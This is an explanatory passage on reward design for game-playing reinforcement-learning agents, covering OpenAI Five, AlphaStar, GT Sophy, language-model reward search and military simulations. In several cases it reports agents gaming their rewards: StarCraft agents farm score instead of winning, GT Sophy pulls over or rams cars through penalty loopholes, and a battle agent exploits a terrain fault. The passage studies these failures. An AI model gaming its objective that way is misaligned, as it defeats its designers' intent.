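Berner and colleagues changed these raw rewards in three ways before training on them. One was to subtract the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. In the invented example, the enemy average is −0.2 for the killer and 0.32 for the victim, so the killer gets 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 and the victim gets −1 − 0.32 = −1.32. After this change, the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero.

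OpenAI says the subtraction prevents "positive-sum situations". The agents learned by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling both teams. Without the subtraction, both teams would have earned more reward if they had stopped fighting and collected gold, and training would have reinforced the truce. The subtraction makes equal gains cancel out. The rule treats whatever helps one team as hurting the other by the same amount. That is true of winning but only roughly true of gold, since an extra 100 gold is of little use to a team about to lose its base.

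The second change made rewards shrink as the match went on. Every reward except the one for winning was multiplied by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the match began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.216 after 30 and about 0.1 after 45. Heroes late in a match can kill many creeps with one stroke, so without this factor the late game would have produced most of the reward and the agents would have learned little about the opening. The formula assumes that the pace of earning grows at about the same rate in every match.

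It also changes how the other rewards compare with winning. Winning is worth 5 throughout the match, while destroying a barracks is worth 6 in the first minute and 1.3 after 30 minutes. It takes five deaths to cancel a win at the start of a match and 23 after half an hour.

The last adjustment, called team spirit, determines how far heroes share their rewards. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

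rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

with τ between 0 and 1. A hero who collects 100 gold earns 0.6 at τ = 0, and its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 1, all five earn 0.12. The team's total is the same either way.

The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, since a team wins or loses together. But a beginner whose reward depends mostly on four teammates can hardly tell which of its own actions helped, so OpenAI Five trained with τ rising from 0.3 to 1. In comparisons covering early training, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, and τ = 0.5 reached moderate skill fastest. The comparisons were too short to test whether τ = 1 is best for strong players.

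Sharing rewards may also affect which tactics an agent can learn. A second training run, Rerun, used the final version of the game from the start, and its agents got worse when they began using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can pick up. OpenAI Five first encountered the item when τ was already 1 and had no such trouble. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards too erratic while heroes still kept part of their own. When they banned the item, Rerun kept improving.

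### How much a distant win counted

The discount factor, γ, changed the balance between winning and everything else even more than the time factor did. Berner and colleagues express it as a horizon, which is the length of a time step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training.

For a hero 30 minutes into a match that its team will win ten minutes later, a horizon of 60 seconds discounts the reward of 5 for winning to about 0.0002, less than the reward for one unit of gold. A horizon of 180 seconds discounts it to 0.18, as much as about 140 units of gold, and a horizon of 840 seconds discounts it to 2.4, or about 1,900 units. These figures leave out team spirit and the subtraction for opponents. Early on, the agents were therefore in effect training on gold, health and kills. The win came to matter only as the horizon grew, although its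 entry in the table was always 5.

Lengthening the horizon of an already skilled agent raised its win rate, but the gains were smaller at the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes). This fits the idea that the intermediate rewards are most useful early in training, when agents cannot connect an action to a win half an hour later.

The researchers found direct evidence that an agent could win more often without earning much more reward. While debugging, one of them replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original, but its reward from the table was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it hardly changed the reward.

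### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage, the agents habitually moved as a group of five along a single lane and fought anyone they met. This brought more reward in the short term, but the team lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues call this a large local minimum, meaning that any small change makes things worse although a much better strategy exists. A hero that left the group would probably have died, and the group would have been weaker without it.

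To break up the group, the researchers assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes at the start of a training match and penalised it 0.15 for every second it spent elsewhere, until a randomly chosen time. In the opening minutes, a hero lost slightly more reward for seven seconds in the wrong lane than for dying, and the penalty for 34 seconds exceeded the reward for winning. The penalty was there only to make heroes try something else, since nobody wanted them to stay in their lanes for its own sake.

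The rule may have been unnecessary. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without it, they found little benefit. They had added it after watching one agent at one stage of training, and by the time they tested it, they had other ways of varying the matches.

Human opponents still noticed a preference for staying together. The Wire reported that OpenAI Five's heroes seemed reluctant to split up in two matches it lost to professionals in August 2018. OpenAI opened the final version to the public for four days in April 2019, and human teams won only 42 of 7,257 games. ONE Esports reported that the only team to win ten in a row did so by split-pushing, attacking in different lanes at once to avoid a big fight. OpenAI Five lost so rarely, though, that grouping may have been a good strategy against most opponents. Berner and colleagues say the final agent moved its heroes around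 the map more often than humans do, and avoided fights when it was behind.

### The monster that agents learned to avoid

Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place on the map, guards the Aegis. The table gave each hero a reward of 5 for taking the Aegis, the same as for winning, but early in training the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan and died if they tried. By the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near Roshan. A larger reward would not have helped, because agents that never fight Roshan never receive it. The delivery robot that stopped making trips had the same problem.

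The researchers kept the reward the same but started the monster Roshan with a random amount of health, between zero and full, in each training match. Heroes who met a nearly dead Roshan could kill it and collect the reward, and then had a reason to attack it when it was stronger.

A similar problem arose when the researchers let the network make a decision that a hand-written script had been making. An agent sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, so it missed the few situations in which the action was useful. The researchers found it safer to introduce new actions gradually, starting with a small share of matches.

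Random variation also helped against unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI's first agent, which played a one-on-one version of the game, beat scripted opponents in March 2017 but struggled against humans. After the researchers randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training, it began to beat humans too.

### Old opponents and a bonus for randomness

An agent that plays only against its latest self needs only the few strategies that beat that version, and can forget how to counter other strategies. To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 20 percent of its training games against older versions. Versions with higher scores were more likely to be chosen, and a version's score fell whenever the current agent beat it, so the agent more often faced versions that were still hard to beat.

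The researchers also used an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. If the policy takes action a with probability pₐ, its entropy is

S = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

For two actions, the entropy S is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50 percent, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 percent. Training maximises the expected reward plus c × S, so the coefficient c sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, much like the weight on novelty in Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike a novelty bonus, the entropy term rewards randomness equally in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

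Early in training, a coefficient of c = 0.01 gave the best results. With no bonus, the agents learned more slowly, which Berner and colleagues attribute to weaker exploration. Coefficients above 0.01 did much worse because they made the actions too random. Later in training, Berner and colleagues lowered the coefficient to 0.001, since a strong player gains little from random moves.

### Training on the result alone

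Berner and colleagues also trained an agent without the intermediate rewards. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results. A random agent has a rating of 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. A scripted opponent that could beat beginners had a rating of about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254.

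The agent trained only on winning and losing reached 155. It learned far more slowly than agents with the full table, and played less effectively at the start of a match than near the end. The researchers were surprised that it learned to beat the scripted opponent at all. This experiment supports the claim that the intermediate rewards saved a great deal of time, which is narrower than the researchers' claim elsewhere in the paper that these rewards were important for successful training. The run was too small to show how good such an agent would become with ten months of training. It also used a horizon of an hour instead of 180 seconds, because with the shorter horizon the result would have been too far off to matter for most of the match. The longer horizon may therefore explain part of the slowdown.

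OpenAI had found much the same in the one-on-one game. An agent trained only on the game's result learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained on the full reward.

### A ready-made score in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies that can number hundreds of units. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017) presented the game as a research environment with a choice of two rewards. One was the result of the match (win, tie or loss). The other was the Blizzard score, which the game calculates from a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. This score changes throughout a match, so it is a much denser reward. According to the paper, however, it correlates with winning only to some extent and isn't zero-sum, so both players can raise their scores at once.

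*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) compared the Blizzard score with the game's result as rewards. Agents trained on the score sometimes kept increasing it instead of attacking the enemy's base, and so missed their best chance to win. Like the boat that circled for targets, they collected a score that was meant to accompany success. Agents trained on the result avoided this and did well against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against harder ones.

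### AlphaStar and human games

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar on the result of each game, without discounting. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

With this reward, the agent is unlikely to discover a new strategy by accident. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, and it has to get thousands of actions right before aircraft help it win. A dense reward for building aircraft would lead the agent to build them without teaching it how to use them, and every other strategy would need its own reward.

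AlphaStar got its strategies from 971,000 recordings of games by the top 22 percent of players. The researchers used them in three ways:

1. Before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to predict what the human players did. After further practice on games won by very strong players, it beat the game's built-in Elite opponent 96 percent of the time.
2. During reinforcement learning, a penalty grew as the agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network.
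3. In some games, the agent received extra rewards for following a strategy taken at random from a human game.

The extra rewards compared what AlphaStar built with what the human had built. One used the edit distance between their first 20 units and buildings, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one build order into the other. If the human built a worker, a barracks and a soldier, and the agent built only a worker and a soldier, the distance is 1. Another compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any time in the game. Each type of reward was active with a probability of 25 percent.

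AlphaStar's training objective was also a weighted sum of the game's result, the extra rewards, the penalty for departing from human play and an entropy bonus. Unlike OpenAI's table, this sum favoured different strategies in different games. An agent rewarded for copying an early attack in one game and a slow build-up in another has to keep practising both.

Vinyals and colleagues tested what the human data contributed by running smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the agents by Elo, on a scale where a player that never acted scored 0, the built-in Very Easy opponent 418 and the built-in Elite opponent 603.

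| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders and unit statistics | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent stayed well below the easiest built-in opponent. Imitation alone produced the largest gain. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 points until the researchers introduced the penalty, which added another 380. The agent therefore needed both a good starting point and something to keep it from abandoning most of what it had copied in favour of whatever was winning at the time.

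### Why recordings could replace weights

OpenAI's table of reward weights and DeepMind's recordings of human games both made up for the sparseness of a win-or-lose reward. The table gave weights to intermediate results. Heroes that wandered at random would sometimes gain a little gold or lose a little health, and could learn from that long before they could win on purpose. AlphaStar had already learned to play from the recordings when reinforcement learning began, so its games had real winners and losers, and the results were enough to show which of its copied strategies worked better.

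Recordings also avoid some of the risks of a reward table. Nobody at DeepMind had to decide how much gold should offset a death, and an agent gains nothing from piling up resources if it then loses. But using recordings introduces other human assumptions. Vinyals and colleagues chose which statistics to copy based on their knowledge of the game, and the penalty pulls the agent towards human habits even where a better strategy exists. The method also needs a large number of recordings, which many tasks don't have.

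The two systems do not provide a controlled comparison, because their games, algorithms and computing budgets all differed. Removing the table slowed learning for OpenAI's agents, but they could still beat a scripted opponent, whereas removing human data left AlphaStar's agents almost helpless within their training budget. One possible reason is that creeps in Dota 2 attack without orders, so a match can progress even when the heroes play badly, while a StarCraft player who gives no orders builds nothing. OpenAI Five also had some human help, since scripts bought its items by following fixed lists for each hero. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar handled comparable decisions with statistics from human replays.

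### A league of opponents

StarCraft has many strategies that beat each other in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that plays only against itself can go round such a circle without getting better. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of current agents and frozen older copies, with three kinds of learner:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone, and played most often against opponents that gave them trouble.
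- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

For the main agents, the chance of meeting an old opponent depended on (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a positive number. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent would meet the first opponent 25 times as often as the second, and would never meet an opponent it always beats.

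Every learner in the league was still trained to win, but they learned different strategies because they faced different opponents. Exploiters could also restart from the imitating network, which let them try new strategies instead of refining their current ones. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

In the smaller experiments, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Elo alone would not have shown how much an agent trained by plain self-play had forgotten. That agent reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 of one that also practised against difficult old opponents. But its win rate against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for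 the agent that practised against old opponents.

Another experiment suggests that agents may learn fewer strategies when they have an easy way to win. Vinyals and colleagues limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, to keep the game fair to humans. When they raised the limit, training produced weaker agents. They suggest that agents able to act faster may have refined their small-scale fighting instead of learning different strategies.

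### Winning without either

Agents can learn some strategy games without a reward table, human recordings or a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a simpler game in which two players spread their armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and trained only against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

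The agent still needed help with exploration. Random play almost never captures a base at least 17 steps away, so Straka and colleagues began with bases only 2 to 6 steps apart. They moved the bases further apart each time the agent won 60 percent of its games against a random opponent. Like OpenAI's randomised monster health, this let the agent succeed by chance without changing the reward. They also used an entropy bonus to keep the policy from settling on narrow strategies too early. Pulling the agent towards several hand-written strategies instead did not improve results.

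An earlier agent for the same game used potential-based shaping. Its developers reported that self-play without shaping led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and that the shaped agent won 71.9 percent of games against the unshaped one. Straka and colleagues tested how long such an advantage lasts by training four agents with each reward. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points. After 48 hours, the lead was 90, and the best unshaped agent had overtaken two of the four shaped ones. They expect the gap to narrow further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long as their final agent, which used about ten times as much experience as the 48-hour runs.

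Shaping and human data can also be temporary. In Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game, taking more cards helps a player survive the next few fights but often leaves a deck too weak for the final bosses. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly rewarded their agents for beating bosses and winning the game. For one character, they also began training with a reward that compared the agent's deck size with that of winning human decks, then later removed it. Their agents won 62 to 77 percent of games at the highest difficulty without any search, compared with 11 to 20 percent for human players of all skill levels.

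## Gran Turismo: pricing collisions in a racing game

A program can read the winner of a Dota 2 or StarCraft II match straight from the game. In motor racing, drivers also have to win fairly, and human judges decide case by case what counts as fair. The developers of Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, therefore had to choose a penalty for collisions without a rule for how large it should be. They set it by hand in 2021, and in 2025 Sony researchers tried using a language model to set it.

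### Racing in front of stewards

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race some of the world's best players in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation game with realistic car physics. Ten times a second, the agent chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It receives a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars.

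Judges called stewards watch the race and penalise bad driving. The game then forces the penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Stewards accept a little accidental contact and decide whether to punish a collision based on context, such as its effect on the cars involved. The agent can't see any of this. It receives a signal that two cars have touched, but no information about who was to blame.

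### The components and their weights

GT Sophy's main reward is its progress along the centre line of the track, in metres. An agent given a fixed penalty for every time step in place of this reward never learned to complete the track, according to an early draft quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, list the weights for a later agent that drives from camera images and has a very similar reward:

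| Component | Measured at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line | 1 |
| Off-course time | −(seconds off course × speed) | 10 |
| Walls | −(seconds touching a wall × speed) | 20 |
| Any collision | −1 for touching another car | 6 |
| Collision speed | −(difference in speed)² | 0.5 |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby car | 3 |
| Steering change | −(change in steering angle) | 0.5 |
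| Steering history | A penalty for turning one way and straight back | 5 |

Time multiplied by speed is distance, so if speeds are in metres per second, driving one metre off course cancels 10 metres of progress, and scraping along one metre of wall cancels 20. Each step in contact with another car incurs a penalty of 6, plus 2 if the cars' speeds differ by 2 metres per second, or 50 if they differ by 10.

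The passing reward counts cars from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind. Overtaking one car through that whole range earns 3 × 60 = 180, which equals the fixed penalty for three seconds of contact. With these weights, a gentle push is worth it if the agent has no clean way past.

The passing reward was added because the original agent, rewarded only for progress, learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a crash by overtaking. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward is meant to change the best policy. The agent loses as much for falling back as it gains for moving up. Wurman and colleagues chose this symmetry to rule out the kind of loop the bicycle agent exploited.

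They also made cutting corners less rewarding. GT Sophy earned no progress reward while off course, and on two of its three tracks the off-course penalty grew with the square of its speed. At Sarthe, the fastest track, the squared penalties became too large, so they made the penalty proportional to speed instead. They also switched off the passing reward in two difficult sequences of bends there, so the agent could not earn it by taking a shortcut.

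*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier agent that drove alone and also had a wall penalty. The paper reports that without this penalty, the car took sharp bends without braking and ground along the wall. A small fixed penalty for contact made no difference, and a larger one made the car brake and stand still. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed solved the problem. Slow scrapes then incurred much smaller penalties than fast ones, so the agent could reduce the penalty by slowing down without having to stop.

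The 2022 version of GT Sophy had a penalty for sliding tyres. The steering penalties came later and were meant to prevent large jerks of the wheel and inconsistent decisions within a short time, according to *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024).

### Too timid or too aggressive

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the agent's driving changed as the team adjusted the collision penalty. In the first tests against skilled players, the penalty applied to every collision, whoever caused it. The agent sometimes braked or gave way when opponents came near, which they could have learned to exploit. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone. This was the easiest way to avoid the penalty, as staying in the dock was for the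 delivery robot.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples of past incidents to train a program to assign blame, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before its first public match, it was shoving cars aside and blocking aggressively in a test against staff of the game's developer, Polyphony Digital. The testers said that stewards would disqualify it from a real event.

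The solution was to add three penalties together:

- A small penalty for any collision, regardless of fault.
- A penalty for running into a car ahead, proportional to the square of the difference in speed.
- At Sarthe only, a further penalty for collisions that looked unsporting. These were rear-end or sideways collisions on a straight, and any collision in a bend unless another car had hit the agent from behind.

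The third rule can still penalise the agent for a collision it didn't cause, such as when a rival swerves into it in the middle of a bend. But mistakes in one rule matter less when several penalties overlap. The small general penalty applied to every collision, so the agent gained less by exploiting loopholes in the other two rules. Because those two rules covered the worst collisions, the general penalty could stay low enough for the agent to keep racing close to other cars.

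### The matches of July and October 2021

A team of four copies of GT Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese players on 2 July 2021. A win was worth 10 points and last place 1, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70. According to Sony AI, the agents received two penalties and a warning for collisions, and the humans received one penalty.

A week after ramming cars in tests, the agents were driving timidly. In replies published by Nature, the researchers say that one agent slowed down at Sarthe and moved over to let a human pass. The agents were also poor at starts and could not catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

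GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 104–52 and took the first two places in all three races. At Sarthe, the race with the most incidents, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. It had become much faster in traffic, but these few races offer little evidence that it was driving more cleanly.

The win can't be attributed to the new collision weights alone either. Between the matches, the team also enlarged the neural network, changed the practice situations and opponents, and made small changes to the rewards and to the information the agent received.

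At Sarthe, the team could not find one policy that suited the whole race, so it used a policy that started well for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front hit a human's car in the first bends and dropped to last place, before recovering to win. In a friendly rematch immediately afterwards, the team used the starting policy for the whole race, with similar results.

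The reward had no component for winning. The discount factor of 0.9896 also means that a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for 0.2 percent as much. J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on automated race cars, noticed that three of the July agents fell behind the leaders while fighting each other for position. An experienced driver would often follow for a while instead, and Gerdes attributed the agents' behaviour to a passing reward with too short a horizon. The October agents still overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass them again. They also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty.

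### What happened when parts were removed

Wurman and colleagues tested the reward components by training agents without them. Without the off-course penalty, the average best lap on one track was 0.6 seconds slower, and the agents stayed within the course on 90 percent of laps instead of 98. In team races where 19.5 points is a tie, removing the passing reward lowered the score from 19.7 to 14.9. Agents trained without collision penalties were much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting.

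Changing the opponents while keeping the same reward function had a similar effect to changing the penalties. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers behaved too predictably. Those that practised against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive.

Practice opponents can matter as much as reward weights. Suppose a clean pass earns 180 points and a crash loses 300, including lost progress (the 300 is invented). If p is the chance of a crash, an attempt earns 180(1 − p) − 300p on average, which is positive when p is below 37.5 percent. An attempt is therefore worthwhile among careful drivers, but may not be among reckless ones, who make crashes more likely. A designer who sees a timid agent could lower the collision penalty when the real problem is the opponents it trained against.

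Opponents also limited what the agent could discover. To slingshot past another car on a long straight, the agent has to follow closely behind it, where air resistance is lower. This situation may not arise in a race, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. They started some practice runs in such situations, much as OpenAI had weakened the monster Roshan so that its agents could learn to fight it.

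The weighted sum also could not settle which saved policy to use. Performance kept fluctuating after it had stopped improving overall, so one policy might be better at overtaking and the next better in tight bends. The team first narrowed thousands of policies to those on the Pareto front of lap time, collisions and time off course. A committee then compared rankings, plots and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. Human judgement of sportsmanship therefore affected the result even where it was not part of the reward. One of Nature's referees objected that human expertise was "seemingly used everywhere". The researchers replied that an agent that has to respect social norms will need it.

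### Finding the weight that matters

GT Sophy is now a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, and version 3.0 came out in December 2025. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the agent's reward as the product of years spent balancing eight components. Balancing a reward is hard even on a small problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Five of the practitioners worked only from the total rewards of example landings. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and the agents trained on their final choices reached the landing pad in 20 percent of tests.

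*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for finding which reward component is driving an agent's decisions. Like Morere and Ramos's agent, which kept the task reward and the exploration bonus separate, the agent here learns a Q-value for each component and acts on their weighted sum.

A component's influence is how much the agent's preferred action would change if the designer left that component out. A component that is about the same for every action has little influence, even if it supplies much of the total. In tests on simpler simulated tasks, the researchers used the method to find components that were hindering exploration, then kept them out of the agent's decisions at first and added them gradually.

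### A language model writes the sum

Eureka, a system published in 2024, used a language model to write many reward functions, trained an agent on each and used the results to improve the next batch. It needed a fitness metric, a number that measures how well each trained agent has done the task. For sportsmanship, nobody had one. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced it with a vision-language model, which can compare drivers from video. Each round of their system has five steps:

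1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the task "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", along with a list of the game's variables. It writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of components, and chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five that best agree with earlier judgements about which drivers were better, using a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient.
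3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, describes up to three minutes of each agent's driving from video and game data. A language model then picks the better driver in each of the ten possible pairs, and the system ranks the agents from these choices.
5. One of the researchers comments on the best agent. The comments, the reward function and the training results go into the next prompt.

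Ma and colleagues ran ten separate searches of four rounds each. Training a full GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Agents in the searches trained for a fifth as long, so each search used as much training as four full agents. The researchers then used the final reward function from each search to train three agents for the full length.

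They tested the resulting drivers in four-lap races from last place against 19 built-in opponents. Any driver that spent more time in collisions or off course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents counted as finishing last. They also tried two simpler versions of the system. One wrote a single reward function per round, as the earlier system Text2Reward had done, and the other replaced the researcher's comments with a language model's.

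| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | | |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | | |
| Best average distance to the leader (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The full system could match or beat a reward function that experts had refined for years, but seven of its ten searches did not beat it. The distances in the table slightly overstate the automated systems' performance, because they come from the best of ten searches. The disqualification rule, however, favours GT Sophy, which could not fail it.

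Ma and colleagues also asked for a driver that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. Human viewers judged that one search was enough for each.

### Where the search failed

The judge was fairly good. It agreed 74 percent of the time with people who knew the game, while those people agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 percent, so it relied heavily on the game's data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and newer ones may do better.

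The filter probably contributed nothing. It became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, and each search had collected just 30 by its last round. The advantage over writing one reward function per round more likely came from training five agents and keeping the best.

By adjusting the weights, Ma and colleagues could make almost all of the generated reward functions agree nearly perfectly with the best one on a sample of recorded driving. The language model had therefore found suitable components nearly every time but often weighted them badly.

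Correcting the weights this way did not always fix the driving. The researchers adjusted two poor reward functions to match the best one, then retrained agents on them. One agent improved, but the other collided more even though it finished higher. Two reward functions can evaluate recorded driving the same way and still lead to different behaviour, because a new agent may encounter situations that the recordings don't cover.

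### Where the assumptions went

With this system, the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress to deduct for a collision. Comparing two drivers is easier than choosing that number, and the judge can do it without a formula for fault. According to Sony AI's 2026 article, the most demanding step in applying reinforcement learning to a new field can be automated when people can state the aims in language. Sportsmanship only partly meets that condition, because the task description mentions it without defining it.

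The prompt still contained other assumptions. It defined a car as out of bounds when any one tyre leaves the track, whereas the threshold for the original GT Sophy was three tyres. It also specified few and simple components, and the researchers had carefully named and explained the game's variables. The language model added further assumptions. For instance, 55 percent of its reward functions rewarded staying near the centre line, although fast drivers use the full width of the track in bends.

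Much of the remaining judgement still came from the researcher's comments, since only three of ten searches stayed within the limits without them. Ma and colleagues did not race these agents against people or have stewards judge them. They measured sportsmanship partly by the total time in contact with other cars, regardless of who was at fault. GT Sophy's developers had started with much the same measure in their first tests.

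## Simulated battles and a simulated economy: pricing losses and equality

GT Sophy's developers had to set a penalty for collisions. The designer of a simulated battle likewise has to set a penalty for losing a unit, which may represent a whole company of soldiers. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory chose such penalties for two simulators in 2021. In 2020, researchers at Salesforce, a business software company, trained a tax planner whose reward was equality multiplied by productivity. Multiplying the two requires no weights, but it still determines how much productivity the planner can give up for a given gain in equality without lowering its reward.

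### Two reward functions for one battle

Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, trained agents to command a brigade in a scenario called TigerClaw. The Blue Force has to cross a wadi, a desert riverbed with few crossing points, then defeat the Red Force and take certain places. They built the scenario first in StarCraft II, whose units they altered to resemble tanks, infantry and artillery, and then in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The two versions had different rewards:

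| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy unit | 10 | 1 |
| Losing a unit | −10 | −1 |
| Damaging an enemy unit | | 0.5 |
| Having a unit damaged | | −0.5 |
| Crossing the wadi | 10 | |
| Retreating back across it | −10 | |
| Every step | | −0.01 per km from the goal |

In the StarCraft II version, the reward for crossing the wadi offsets the penalty for losing one unit. The penalty for retreating equals the reward for crossing, so the agent can't accumulate reward by looping, as the bicycle agent did.

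The OpSim version penalises distance instead. Ten steps spent 10 km from the goal incur a penalty of 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, the same as losing a unit. Waiting ten steps at that distance for artillery support therefore lowers the total reward unless it saves at least one unit. The penalty could even favour losses if it applied to each unit separately and stopped when the unit was destroyed. A unit stuck 10 km away for more than ten steps would then reduce the reward more by surviving than by being destroyed at the start.

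The rates in practice may differ from those in the table. Goecks and colleagues report an average reward of 195 for the Blue Force in OpSim, but at the table's rates, destroying eight or nine enemy units should earn only about 13, even if each was damaged first. The simulator probably counted some rewards many times, perhaps at every step or for every unit.

After 212,000 simulated battles, the OpSim agent cut average friendly losses to 0.4 units, from about 4 under a commander that followed rules written by military experts, and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It attacked only with its most lethal units, such as Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept vulnerable ones out of the fight. In StarCraft II, the agent did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units, although the human fought only ten battles.

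### A fault in the simulator and a fault in the reward

In early experiments, an agent drove armoured vehicles across terrain that should have been impassable. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the simulator, and note that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone examines the trained agent's behaviour. Correcting the simulator would be enough to prevent this exploit, as with the walking robot that slid along the ground.

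They also worry that agents will sacrifice units whenever this raises the final reward, which a human commander might not accept. Even a perfect simulator would not prevent this, because the stated reward favours such trades. At the StarCraft II weights, losing four units to destroy five earns 10 points. The designers can raise the penalty for losses, but Goecks and colleagues say that balancing it against the other goals is difficult. If the penalty is too high, the agent may avoid fighting altogether, much as GT Sophy pulled over to let everyone pass.

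In the OpSim scenario, the agent could destroy more enemies while losing fewer units, so its low losses are little evidence of what it would do if it had to choose between the two.

### Prices in newer simulations

Several simulations from 2026 publish their rewards in enough detail to work out similar rates. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (October 2026) uses

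r = 10z + 0.3h + 0.2b + 0.6a + 0.5u

where z is 1 for a win, −1 for any other declared ending and 0 if time runs out. The other terms count actions: h for gathering or returning resources, b for ordering buildings, a for attacking enemy positions (minus attacks on friendly ones) and u for ordering combat units. The agent gets the attack reward whether or not the attack does any damage. Without discounting, 17 extra attacks earn 10.2, slightly more than a win, so an agent could gain by prolonging a fight until time runs out. The paper acknowledges that these rewards need not rank policies in the same order as their win rates.

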